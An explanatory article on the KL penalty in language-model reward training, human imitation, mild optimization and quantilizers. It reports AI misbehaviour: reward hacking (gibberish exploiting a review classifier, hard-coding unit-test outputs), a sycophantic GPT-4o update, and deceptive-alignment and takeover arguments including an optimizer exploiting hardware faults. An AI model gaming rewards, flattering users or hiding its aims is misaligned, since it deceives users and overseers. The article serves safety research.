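# The KL penalty in language model training and the idea of safety by staying close to human behaviour

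## Reward training, reference models and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is a term that developers subtract from the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model produces outputs, receives scores for them and shifts towards the outputs that score well. The penalty grows as the model's outputs drift from those of an earlier, fixed model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951 as a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The fixed model learned mostly from text that people wrote, so a model that stays close to it also stays, in some sense, close to human behaviour.

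Before the KL penalty became common, AI alignment researchers had proposed a similar restraint on safety grounds. It would let an AI system improve on human behaviour only to a limited degree. A quantilizer, for instance, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of the actions a person might take, whereas an ordinary optimiser picks the highest-scoring action. How closely the KL penalty follows this idea depends partly on the details of training.

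### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability for each possible action. A language model is a policy, and either single tokens or whole answers can be treated as its actions.

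Training begins with a base model, which learns only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. A base model imitates text well but is often unhelpful. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. The paper points out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

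They closed the gap in stages. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, continuing the same imitative training on a much smaller and more careful set of texts (about 13,000 prompts). Contractors also ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict these preferences. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The difference between two answers' numbers gives the log odds that a human judge will prefer one to the other. Finally, the researchers used a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its answers scored higher with the reward model. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

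The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Later pipelines keep this sequence of stages but change the sources of the demonstrations and rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training of ChatGPT as supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", followed by reinforcement learning on reward signals from a variety of sources. Even the demonstrations, then, are no longer purely human. The reward does not have to come from a model of human preferences either. For mathematics and programming, developers often use a verifiable reward, computed by a check such as running a unit test or comparing the output with a known answer.

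### Proxy reward and true utility

All these scores are proxy rewards. They stand in for the true utility, meaning what people actually want, which training cannot measure directly. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write $U = V + X$, where $U$ is the proxy reward, $V$ the true utility and $X$ the error. Training pushes $U$ up, but the score alone cannot show whether the increase came from $V$ or $X$.

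An early experiment shows how far a reward can diverge from human judgement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue excerpts from books. As a substitute for human judgement, they used a classifier trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, and rewarded continuations it rated as positive. A reader would want a cheerful continuation that also made sense. Without a KL penalty, the model continued a passage about a woman's love for a man with strings of words that included "sound flowed instantly" and then "easily" several times over. The classifier had been trained on real reviews, so it had not learned that such strings are worthless.

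Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high proxy reward in a way that does not serve the true utility. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), explains it as an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Early in training, a higher score usually reflects better answers. Stronger optimisation then moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score is least reliable.

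Bad outputs are harder to spot when they are fluent than when they are gibberish. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal had probably contributed, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but it blamed a combination of changes. Models can also exploit verifiable rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the example of language models that hard-code the outputs a unit test expects instead of writing a general program.

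*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates one formal definition of reward hacking, due to Laidlaw and colleagues. The definition applies to a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward over a reference policy's behaviour, and so looks like a reasonable target. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. This is a natural standard for the KL penalty, because a developer can always get the reference policy's true reward by doing no reward training.

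### KL divergence

To penalise drift, a developer needs a number for it. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the trained policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability under the reference model, the fixed model from which the penalty measures drift. The KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

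The fraction inside the logarithm, called the probability ratio, is an answer's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the trained policy's outputs, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it has no general upper limit.

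Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After training, the policy gives each with probability 0.5. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

Exchanging the two distributions gives about 0.37 nats, so KL divergence is not symmetric. Practitioners often call it "KL distance", but Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is not a distance in the mathematical sense.

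The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model penalises taking up unusual behaviour heavily, but it can penalise dropping behaviour only lightly. Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1. A policy that always gives A has lost one of the two behaviours entirely, yet its divergence is only $\ln(1/0.9)$, about 0.11 nats. A policy that always gives B has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1)$, about 2.30 nats. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that the divergence becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to an answer that has probability zero under the reference. Someone who wants to stop a system from doing things that no person would do therefore has reason to prefer this direction of the divergence to the reverse.

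For real answers, the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right],$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}$ means the average over answers from the trained policy. Small drifts add up. An average of 0.01 nats per token looks negligible, but over an answer of 1,000 tokens it comes to 10 nats. At 10 nats, the geometric mean of the probability ratio is $e^{10}$, so a typical answer is about 22,000 times likelier under the trained policy than under the reference. Any figure for KL divergence means little until one knows whether it refers to a token or to a whole answer.

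Nobody can compute the sum over all possible answers exactly, because there are infinitely many strings. Instead, developers sample answers from the trained policy, score each one under both models and average the differences in log probability. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows that this simple estimate is right on average but noisy, and can even be negative. In the two-answer case, drawing A contributes −0.59 and drawing B contributes 1.61, so a small sample containing only As gives a negative estimate, although the true divergence is 0.51. The paper's method reduces the noise by still sampling the text but computing the divergence exactly at each token, over the whole vocabulary.

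### The objective with β

The usual training objective is the expected proxy reward minus a multiple of the divergence:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\right].$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the proxy reward, and the coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises drift from the reference model. If answer B in the example above earns a reward of 1 and answer A earns 0, moving from the reference model to the even split raises the expected reward from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4, and incurs a penalty of 0.51β. The penalty outweighs the gain when β is 1, but it is only about 0.05 when β is 0.1, so the move then improves the objective. The optimal policy reweights the reference model's answers by an exponential of their reward, so it never gives probability to an answer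 that has zero probability under the reference model.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that the reward model's score usually arrives once, at the end of the answer, while implementations spread the KL penalty across the tokens. Each token in the answer lowers the total reward if the trained policy gives it a higher probability than the reference model does, and raises it if the probability is lower.

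Whether a β is large depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that its scores had a variance of 1 on the original model's outputs, and they set β to 0.1 for one of their tasks, summarising news articles. Each nat of divergence therefore lowered the reward by a tenth of a standard deviation. In other experiments, they adjusted β during training until the divergence settled at 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 nats for descriptive ones, over continuations of only 24 tokens. Targeting a total divergence is close to setting a KL budget, a cap on the divergence a policy may accumulate over a whole answer or episode.

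The choice of reference model matters as much as β does. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the reference is typically a frozen copy of either the base model or the model after fine-tuning on demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues used the fine-tuned model. Lambert says the reference can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. The penalty then doesn't count drift from before the checkpoint, including any reward hacking the earlier round produced.

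Many reinforcement learning algorithms also limit how far the policy moves in a single update, and some use KL divergence to do it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* distinguishes this limit from the KL penalty. The KL penalty compares the policy with a fixed reference model, while the update limit compares it with its own previous version, so many small updates can still take the policy far from where it started.

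### Three senses of the question

Developers have given several reasons for the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues named three: it keeps the outputs varied, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and in their story tasks it helped define the task, because the human judges rated only style and the penalty had to supply coherence. Ouyang and colleagues added it to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model. Kwa and colleagues call limiting the damage from reward errors its main purpose. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis on the subject, says the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood" despite the popularity of RLHF, and proposes reading the whole objective as a form of Bayesian inference. Whether the KL penalty continues the older safety proposals is therefore three separate questions, which may have different answers.

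The KL penalty and a quantilizer both keep a system near a starting distribution, but they may limit different quantities, so a guarantee that follows from one limit may not follow from the other. The two methods need to be compared by how much harm each still allows when the proxy reward is wrong.

The historical question is whether the people who introduced the KL penalty into language model training took it from the safety proposals or from somewhere else. Similar formulas are not enough to answer this, because the same term could be used either to keep text fluent or to keep an agent safe.

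The earlier designs were meant to keep a system near a trusted policy, meaning behaviour that people would be content to stay near, such as that of careful human demonstrators. Whether the KL penalty does this in practice depends partly on the reference model. A model of internet text is at best an approximation to a trusted policy, and a model that has learned partly from other models' answers is a different approximation. The result also depends on how the errors in the reward are distributed, on the size of β, and on whether developers use the penalty at all. By 2026 many did not. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the penalty is disappearing from the training of models that work as agents with tools.

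## Human imitation as a limit on AI behaviour

The simplest way to keep an AI system close to human behaviour is to have it predict what a person would do in its position and then do that, with no reward involved. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, discussed this design in a series of blog posts in the mid-2010s. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), he pointed out that translation systems already copied human translators, and object recognition systems copied the people who had labelled the images.

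Christiano's *Against mimicry* calls such a system a copycat and gives a short argument for its safety. A copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it will not devise an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless its user would. Nobody has to list the dangerous actions in advance or write down what people value. Christiano thought this ruled out most catastrophes in an unusually simple and robust way, but he still considered the approach seriously flawed, for reasons he explains in the rest of the post.

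### The trusted human as a target

In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, turned the idea into a research problem. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues called it robust human imitation in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and credited Christiano with a strong influence on it. Writing a fully aligned objective by hand looked impossibly difficult to them, and a learned objective might differ from the intended one in cases nobody had yet discovered. A cautious system could consult a person whenever its training left the right action unclear. They extended this to every action, so that the system's whole objective was to do what a trusted human would have done after some time to think. A system that met this objective correctly would produce an outcome no worse than if the trusted human had held the system's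 capabilities.

The hard part is scoring the imitation. A system rewarded for matching someone's considered judgement has a reason to discover that judgement by any available means, including, in their example, brain surgery on the person. They therefore left open whether anyone could define a measurable objective on which better imitation always scores better. In their concrete version, a system receives questions in ordinary language and must answer as a particular person would, after learning from a large collection of that person's earlier answers. This is close to the fine-tuning on demonstrations that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. One candidate objective was adversarial, with a second system trying to tell the machine's answers from the person's and the first learning to fool it. But if the second system understands grammar and not content, the first will learn only to write grammatically.

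Christiano's more basic objection was that machines cannot copy people exactly, and the closest copy a machine can manage may be a bad one. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in about three seconds, succeeding 95% of the time and knocking the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail in just the way the person does. Since the person never stacks slowly, the KL divergence of the robot from the person is infinite if the robot ever succeeds. If the robot fails every time, the divergence is only $\ln(1/0.05)$, about 3.0 nats, so the closest imitation is a robot that always drops the blocks.

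That calculation takes the divergence in the same direction as the KL penalty does. Michael Cohen, who defended imitation in his 2019 post *Just Imitate Humans?*, replied that an imitator should work like a good statistical predictor and minimise the divergence of the person from the imitator. It would then learn to do everything the person does, as far as it can. Base models minimise this second divergence when they learn to predict text, but it gives only a small penalty for inhuman behaviour. An imitator that puts 1% of its probability on things no person would do, and otherwise matches the person perfectly, has a divergence of about 0.01 nats. In the KL penalty's direction, the same imitator's divergence is infinite. So learning to predict people does not provide the copycat's guarantee. The KL penalty's direction does enforce something like it, but relative to a reference model rather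 than an actual person.

### What imitation bounds, and the ceiling

Perfect imitation gives a very strong guarantee. Write $\pi_H$ for the trusted human's policy and $\pi$ for the imitator's. If the two are identical, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[c(a)] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_H}[c(a)]$$

for every function $c$ of the action $a$. If $c$ measures harm, the imitator does exactly as much harm on average as the person would, and nobody needs to know what $c$ is. But $c$ can equally well measure usefulness, and then the same equation says that the imitator is no more useful than the person. The ceiling on ability follows from the guarantee itself.

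The slogan about never doing anything you wouldn't do describes a weaker property, that $\pi(a) = 0$ wherever $\pi_H(a) = 0$. This limits the kinds of act the system can take, but not how well it performs them or how often it picks the bad ones. The robot that always drops the blocks satisfies this property, although it fails twenty times as often as the person. The limit also applies to each imitator separately. In a 2019 post, Cohen imagined recording the keyboard responses of a group of people in a house, learning their joint policy, and running very many copies much faster than people think, perhaps enough to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. Each keystroke would be of a human kind, but together the copies would have an effect that no household has ever had.

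To raise the limit that imitation places on a system's ability, Christiano suggested letting the person giving the demonstrations use AI assistants, then training the next system to imitate the person and assistants together. For example, a robot might first learn basic movements, which a person could then string together to demonstrate a harder task. Repeating the process might eventually take the system well past unaided human ability. It is less clear how much of the original guarantee would remain, since the system would no longer be imitating only a human.

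Christiano also looked for a way round the blocks problem in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* (2015). In this scheme, the person performs the task in a way that is easy for the machine to copy, and an evaluator tries to tell the two apart. The machine tries to pass for the person, while the person tries to pass for the machine but always completes the task. In the blocks case, the person would learn to stack slowly. Only the person optimises for consequences in the world, which is the source of the scheme's safety. The drawback is that the machine can learn only what both can do in the same way. Christiano noted that if the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the scheme cannot teach the machine to move at all.

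Taylor and colleagues doubted that imitation would even match human performance on hard tasks. To imitate an engineer designing a new jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, and building that model could be harder than learning engineering directly.

### Whether a good imitator could cause extinction

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes the fullest case that imitation is safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. A more capable imitator should imitate people better, which makes this outcome less likely. By contrast, a more capable system that maximises a proxy reward is better at finding the reward's errors.

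Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which involve some part of the imitator pursuing aims of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the MIRI agenda, had raised two of them. He argued that accurate prediction requires decisions about what to think about, and that whatever makes those decisions has a goal it could serve better by seizing more resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that these decisions have never had a visible effect outside the computation. A model of the world in which they affect only the computation fits all the evidence and is simpler, so the decision-making part would have no reason to consider effects outside it. Yudkowsky also argued that a system able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept that the imitator contains a planning routine, but say that such a routine takes a goal and a list of possible actions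 and returns a plan, which nothing in the imitator carries out.

Three more objections concern what a predictor might infer from its data. David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler rule to learn than "achieve it as a person would". Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit all its data, and no human in the data took over the world to make sure of finishing a job. Gwern Branwen had imagined a text predictor concluding that it was in the origin story of a superintelligence and continuing the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author can write that a character takes over the world but cannot write a plan that would work. Christiano objected that a predictor might come to explain its data as a broadcast by simulated beings, who match human behaviour until a well-timed "mistake" serves their interests. Cohen and Hutter argue that the same explanation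 without the beings would always be simpler.

The last objection Cohen and Hutter consider is deceptive alignment, which they adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others. A neural network might develop an agent within it that has its own aims. The agent would imitate people well during training so that training doesn't change those aims, then pursue them once the network is in use. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent would contribute nothing to accuracy. During training it would only approve the output of the part that does the imitating, and "a rock could do that". Training should therefore gradually remove the agent. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built.

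Krueger had already given a good reply to this defence in the discussion under Cohen's 2019 post. Cohen's reasoning fits an ideal statistical predictor, which discards a hypothesis as soon as the data contradict it. Krueger expected a neural network to learn in bursts. It might learn to plan in general before it learned the limits and bad habits of human planning, and it would be dangerous in between. This danger arises during training, so a developer who ran only the finished model would avoid some of it.

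Other critics questioned whether people are safe to imitate. When Vasco Grilo posted a draft of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on the Effective Altruism Forum (Grilo, 2024), Matthew Barnett agreed with its conclusion but called the argument weak. He wrote that people have never taken total control because they were never able to, and that there is "zero data" on what they would do if they could. Grilo replied that most people lose interest in taking risks for more wealth once they have plenty, that they gain power gradually, and that a good imitator would do the same. Barnett still thought that imitators would be safe mainly because they would not be very powerful. Geoffrey Miller added that some people want human extinction, or at least a great many deaths.

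Barnett's distinction seriously weakens the first half of the argument. History shows what people do with the power they have had, and an imitator with much more power would be extrapolating. The second half, that few people would accept extinction, still holds, but it depends on the motives of whoever is being imitated. Miller's point is therefore important for language models, because a base model learns from almost everyone who writes on the web. Even with a well-chosen person to copy, the imitator may be only approximate. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem.

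### Conditioning a predictive model

A base model can imitate many different people, and a user can try to select the good ones. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a predictor of the text that would appear in its training data. A prompt is then a condition, and the model predicts what would come next given that the prompt exists. They gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote a report describing a purported solution. The added context changed whose work the model was predicting, although it is impossible to tell from the text whether the report was the model's best attempt.

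They argue that a pure imitator would not be expected to exceed the people it learned from, whereas a predictor can do somewhat better by extrapolating to people it has never seen, such as a better researcher or a team with more time. The predictor is still limited to what some conceivable human could write.

Asking a model for work far better than people produce is also dangerous, because the model may predict what an AI system would write, and that system might be malign. Chess offers a comparison. In 1990 the most likely source of an exceptionally strong game was an exceptional human player, but by 2022 it was a computer. The model need not be superintelligent for this to matter, since even a rough guess at what a malign system would write could manipulate readers. One GPT-3.5 model ended an article on the future of AI with the statement that an AI writer had written it. Hubinger and colleagues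 expect the problem to grow as AI systems produce more of the web's text. One of their remedies is for users to request only what people could plausibly have written, which means limiting their requests for safety even when the model could do better.

Hubinger and colleagues connect the idea of conditioning a predictor to the KL penalty. On the Bayesian reading of the RLHF objective, the reference model is a prior, the reward is evidence, and β controls how strongly the evidence counts. Training with the penalty would then be another way of conditioning the predictor, and without the penalty the reward would override the prior. They consider this account of RLHF plausible but uncertain. A model needs mechanisms for long-term planning to predict people, because people plan, and reward training might turn those mechanisms into an agent that pursues reward for itself. They think some KL regularisation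 would help to prevent this. Even if it did, the reward would not determine which condition the model had learned, because "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" can earn the same score.

### Mild optimization

Imitation avoids the dangers of optimising for results by not doing so. In the MIRI agenda, Taylor and colleagues also considered keeping the goal but limiting the effort, which they called mild optimization. They wanted systems that achieve their goals pretty well, with pretty high probability, using plans that are clever enough but not as clever as possible. Setting a modest goal does not achieve this, because a system told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips might use every resource it can get to make certain that it has made 1,000 and that its sensors work.

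A natural remedy is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting any option that is good enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested it for AI systems, while acknowledging its main flaw, which is that it sets a minimum standard for success but doesn't limit how extreme a plan can be. Suppose a system must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips and may adopt any plan with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. That plan easily passes the test, so the system stops looking and carries it out.

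Machine learning already had ways to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Regularisation adds a penalty that discourages this, and early stopping ends training before it happens. Taylor and colleagues saw early stopping as a rough, ad hoc kind of mild optimization. But they knew of nobody who had yet tried to regularise against excessive optimization, and they noted that it was unclear how to measure optimization. They suggested building games with exploitable glitches and looking for methods that score well without using the glitches.

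The KL penalty is based on the divergence from a reference model, which measures how unusual the system's behaviour has become. This is related to, but different from, how strongly the system is optimizing. For example, the robot that always drops its blocks has a divergence of 3 nats from the person but achieves nothing. Quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2015, limit optimization in a different way.

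## Quantilizers and their cost guarantee

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, wrote *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* for a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society. The paper sets out the idea of choosing at random among the best-scoring human actions. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, describes the design as a compromise between a human and a maximiser, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action.

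The announcement gives the example of a system that has to cure cancer. A maximiser with a badly specified objective might lower cancer rates by giving people another fatal illness. People who work on cancer almost never do this, so a quantilizer that draws on their behaviour would rarely do it either, however well the plan scored.

### How a quantilizer chooses

A designer supplies a base distribution $\gamma$, a proxy reward $U$ and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. The base distribution gives each action a probability, often the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy reward and keeps the top ones until their base probabilities add up to $q$. It discards the rest, divides the remaining probabilities by $q$ so that they sum to 1, and draws one action at random from them.

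Usually the total would overshoot $q$ at some action on the boundary. The quantilizer then keeps only as much of that action's probability as it needs. Writing $Q_q(a)$ for the probability that a $q$-quantilizer takes action $a$,

$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above the boundary,} \\ \text{the remaining probability} & \text{if } a \text{ is on the boundary,} \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below it.} \end{cases}$$

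A 0.5-quantilizer picks a random better-than-median action, and a 0.01-quantilizer picks one at random from the top 1%. With $q = 1$, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As $q$ approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that have some probability under the base distribution.

### The cost bound

The definition caps the probability ratio. An action above the boundary becomes exactly $1/q$ times likelier than it was under the base distribution, and every other action gets less than that or the same, so

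$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the hidden cost of an action, the amount by which the proxy reward overrates it. This is the error $X$ in $U = V + X$. Suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim Q_q}[c(a)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \gamma}[c(a)].$$

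The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. This bound is interesting for safety because its proof does not use the values of $c$. A designer who trusts the base distribution does not have to know which actions are harmful, or why.

The quantilizer's expected cost can be up to $1/q$ times that of perfect imitation, but it can also do better than the person.

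### A worked example

Suppose the base distribution takes an ordinary action with probability 0.899, a good one with probability 0.1 and an exploit with probability 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 10. The exploit also has a hidden cost of 100, so its true utility is −90.

A 0.1-quantilizer fills its probability allowance of 0.1 from the top of the ranking. The exploit takes up 0.001 and good actions take up the remaining 0.099, so ordinary actions are excluded. Dividing by 0.1 gives the exploit a probability of 0.01 and good actions 0.99. The expected cost rises from 0.1 to 1, the full tenfold increase that the bound allows.

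| $q$ | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected hidden cost | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.899 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.798 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 10 | −8.1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | −90 |

At $q = 0.1$ the quantilizer does nine times as well as imitation by the true measure, but a slightly smaller $q$ eliminates the gain. For any $q$ from 0.001 to 0.101, the expected true utility in this example is $1 - 0.091/q$, which is zero at $q = 0.091$ and negative below that. The proxy reward keeps rising as $q$ decreases down the table, so a developer who tuned $q$ by watching the proxy would see steady improvement even after the system began to do more harm than good.

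### Optimality and what it assumes

Taylor also proved that no other rule gets more proxy reward under the same guarantee. Suppose a designer wants a rule $P$ whose expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, whatever the costs turn out to be. Then $P$ can't make any action more than $1/q$ times as likely as the base distribution does, because all of the hidden cost might lie on that action. Each action's probability is therefore capped at $\gamma(a)/q$. A quantilizer gets the most proxy reward under these caps by filling the best action up to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

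Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, puts the result in terms of true utility. If the base distribution's expected hidden cost is at most $k$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim Q_q}[V(a)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim Q_q}[U(a)] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

In the example, $k$ is 0.1, and the guaranteed minimum at $q = 0.1$ is 1.09 − 1 = 0.09. The quantilizer gets exactly this minimum because all the cost comes from an action it takes as often as the cap permits. A rule that ever takes an action outside the base distribution has no guaranteed minimum, because the base distribution does not limit what that action might cost.

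The theorem gives the best rule for a given $q$, but the designer must choose $q$ using an estimate of $k$. An error in that estimate matters a good deal. For example, if the exploit's hidden cost were 200 instead of 100, the 0.1-quantilizer's expected true utility would be −0.91.

The theorem is also a worst-case result, for a designer who doesn't know which actions are costly. A designer who knows that the worst actions have the highest scores can do better by cutting off the very top of the ranking as well as the bottom. In the example, discarding the top 0.1% would remove the exploit and raise the true utility to 1. A reply in the online discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* accepts this when most of the disasters are around the 99.99th percentile and actions at the 99th are good enough. Without such knowledge, the cut isn't justified, since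 the harmful actions might equally well be the ones just below it.

### Sampling, and the number of bits

Sampling can approximate a quantilizer without ranking every possible action, which would be infeasible for something like written answers. The system draws $N$ actions from the base distribution, scores them, and chooses one at random from the top $m$. With 1,000 samples and $m = 100$, this approximates a 0.1-quantilizer.

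The approximation affects how good the chosen action is, but the cap on the probability ratio holds exactly. An action $a$ appears $N\gamma(a)$ times in the sample on average, and each copy is selected with probability at most $1/m$. The probability of choosing $a$ is therefore at most $(N/m)\,\gamma(a)$, which is the quantilizer's cap with $q = m/N$. If $m$ is 1, the procedure is best-of-$n$ sampling, a common way to get better answers from a language model.

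Sampling takes a lot of computation when $q$ is small. A one-in-a-million quantilizer needs at least a million samples for every choice. An efficient search might find equally good actions much faster, but the designer would then need another way to enforce the cap.

In the sampling procedure, picking one item from a list of $1/q$ samples takes $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of information. A quantilizer is therefore roughly as capable as a perfect optimizer that can affect the world only by sending that many bits, which somebody uses to pick from a list of things a person might do. This is about 3.3 bits for $q = 0.1$ and about 20 bits for $q = 10^{-6}$.

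One could conclude from this reading that quantilizers add little, because alignment researchers had already considered confining a powerful system to a narrow output channel, and many found the idea unsatisfactory. This objection is strongest when the base distribution consists of random strategies. Nearly all random movements of a robot achieve nothing, so $q$ must be tiny before the robot does anything useful, and by then the selection may be strong enough to find something dangerous. With a human base distribution, the same 20 bits can only pick out one of a million things that a person might have done.

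The two systems could also differ internally even if their choices were statistically alike. A strong optimizer behind a narrow channel might find another way to affect the world, such as by exploiting a fault in its own hardware, while a program that draws samples and sorts them does not search for one.

### Repeated choices

The bound applies to one choice. If a quantilizer makes $T$ choices in a row and applies the rule separately to each, every step can multiply the probability of what happens by $1/q$. A whole sequence can then become up to

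$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^T$$

times likelier than it was under the base distribution. At $q = 0.1$, three choices already permit a factor of 1,000. Even the very lenient $q = 0.9$, which discards only the worst tenth of the options, permits a factor of about 38,000 over 100 choices. To keep the total factor down to 10 over those 100 choices, a designer would have to set $q$ to about 0.977 at each one, and the system would be close to a pure imitator.

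Treating the whole sequence as a single action restores the original bound. Taylor illustrated the difference with two games. In each game, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that many points. The base distribution is uniform and $q$ is one eighth. Quantilizing each game separately draws both numbers from between 0.875 and 1, a pair that the base distribution produces once in 64 tries. If all the hidden cost lies in those pairs, the expected cost rises 64-fold. Quantilizing the two games together draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and the expected cost rises only eightfold.

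For a language model, the guarantee therefore depends on whether whole answers or individual tokens are quantilized. Quantilizing whole answers increases the expected harm per answer by a factor of at most $1/q$, but if each token is quantilized, the limit grows exponentially with the length of the answer and soon becomes too large to be useful.

The compounding does no damage if the cost of a sequence is the sum of separate costs from unrelated choices. Each cost then rises by a factor of at most $1/q$, and so does the total. Taylor thought it dangerous to rely on this, and gave the example of a system that buys or sells a single share every minute. The base distribution does each with probability one half, so no trade can become more than twice as likely as before. Suppose another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes runs the resulting file as a program.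 A certain pattern of individually harmless trades could then start a dangerous AI. Independent quantilization would be very unlikely to produce that pattern by chance, but a limit on the probability of each trade does not rule it out.

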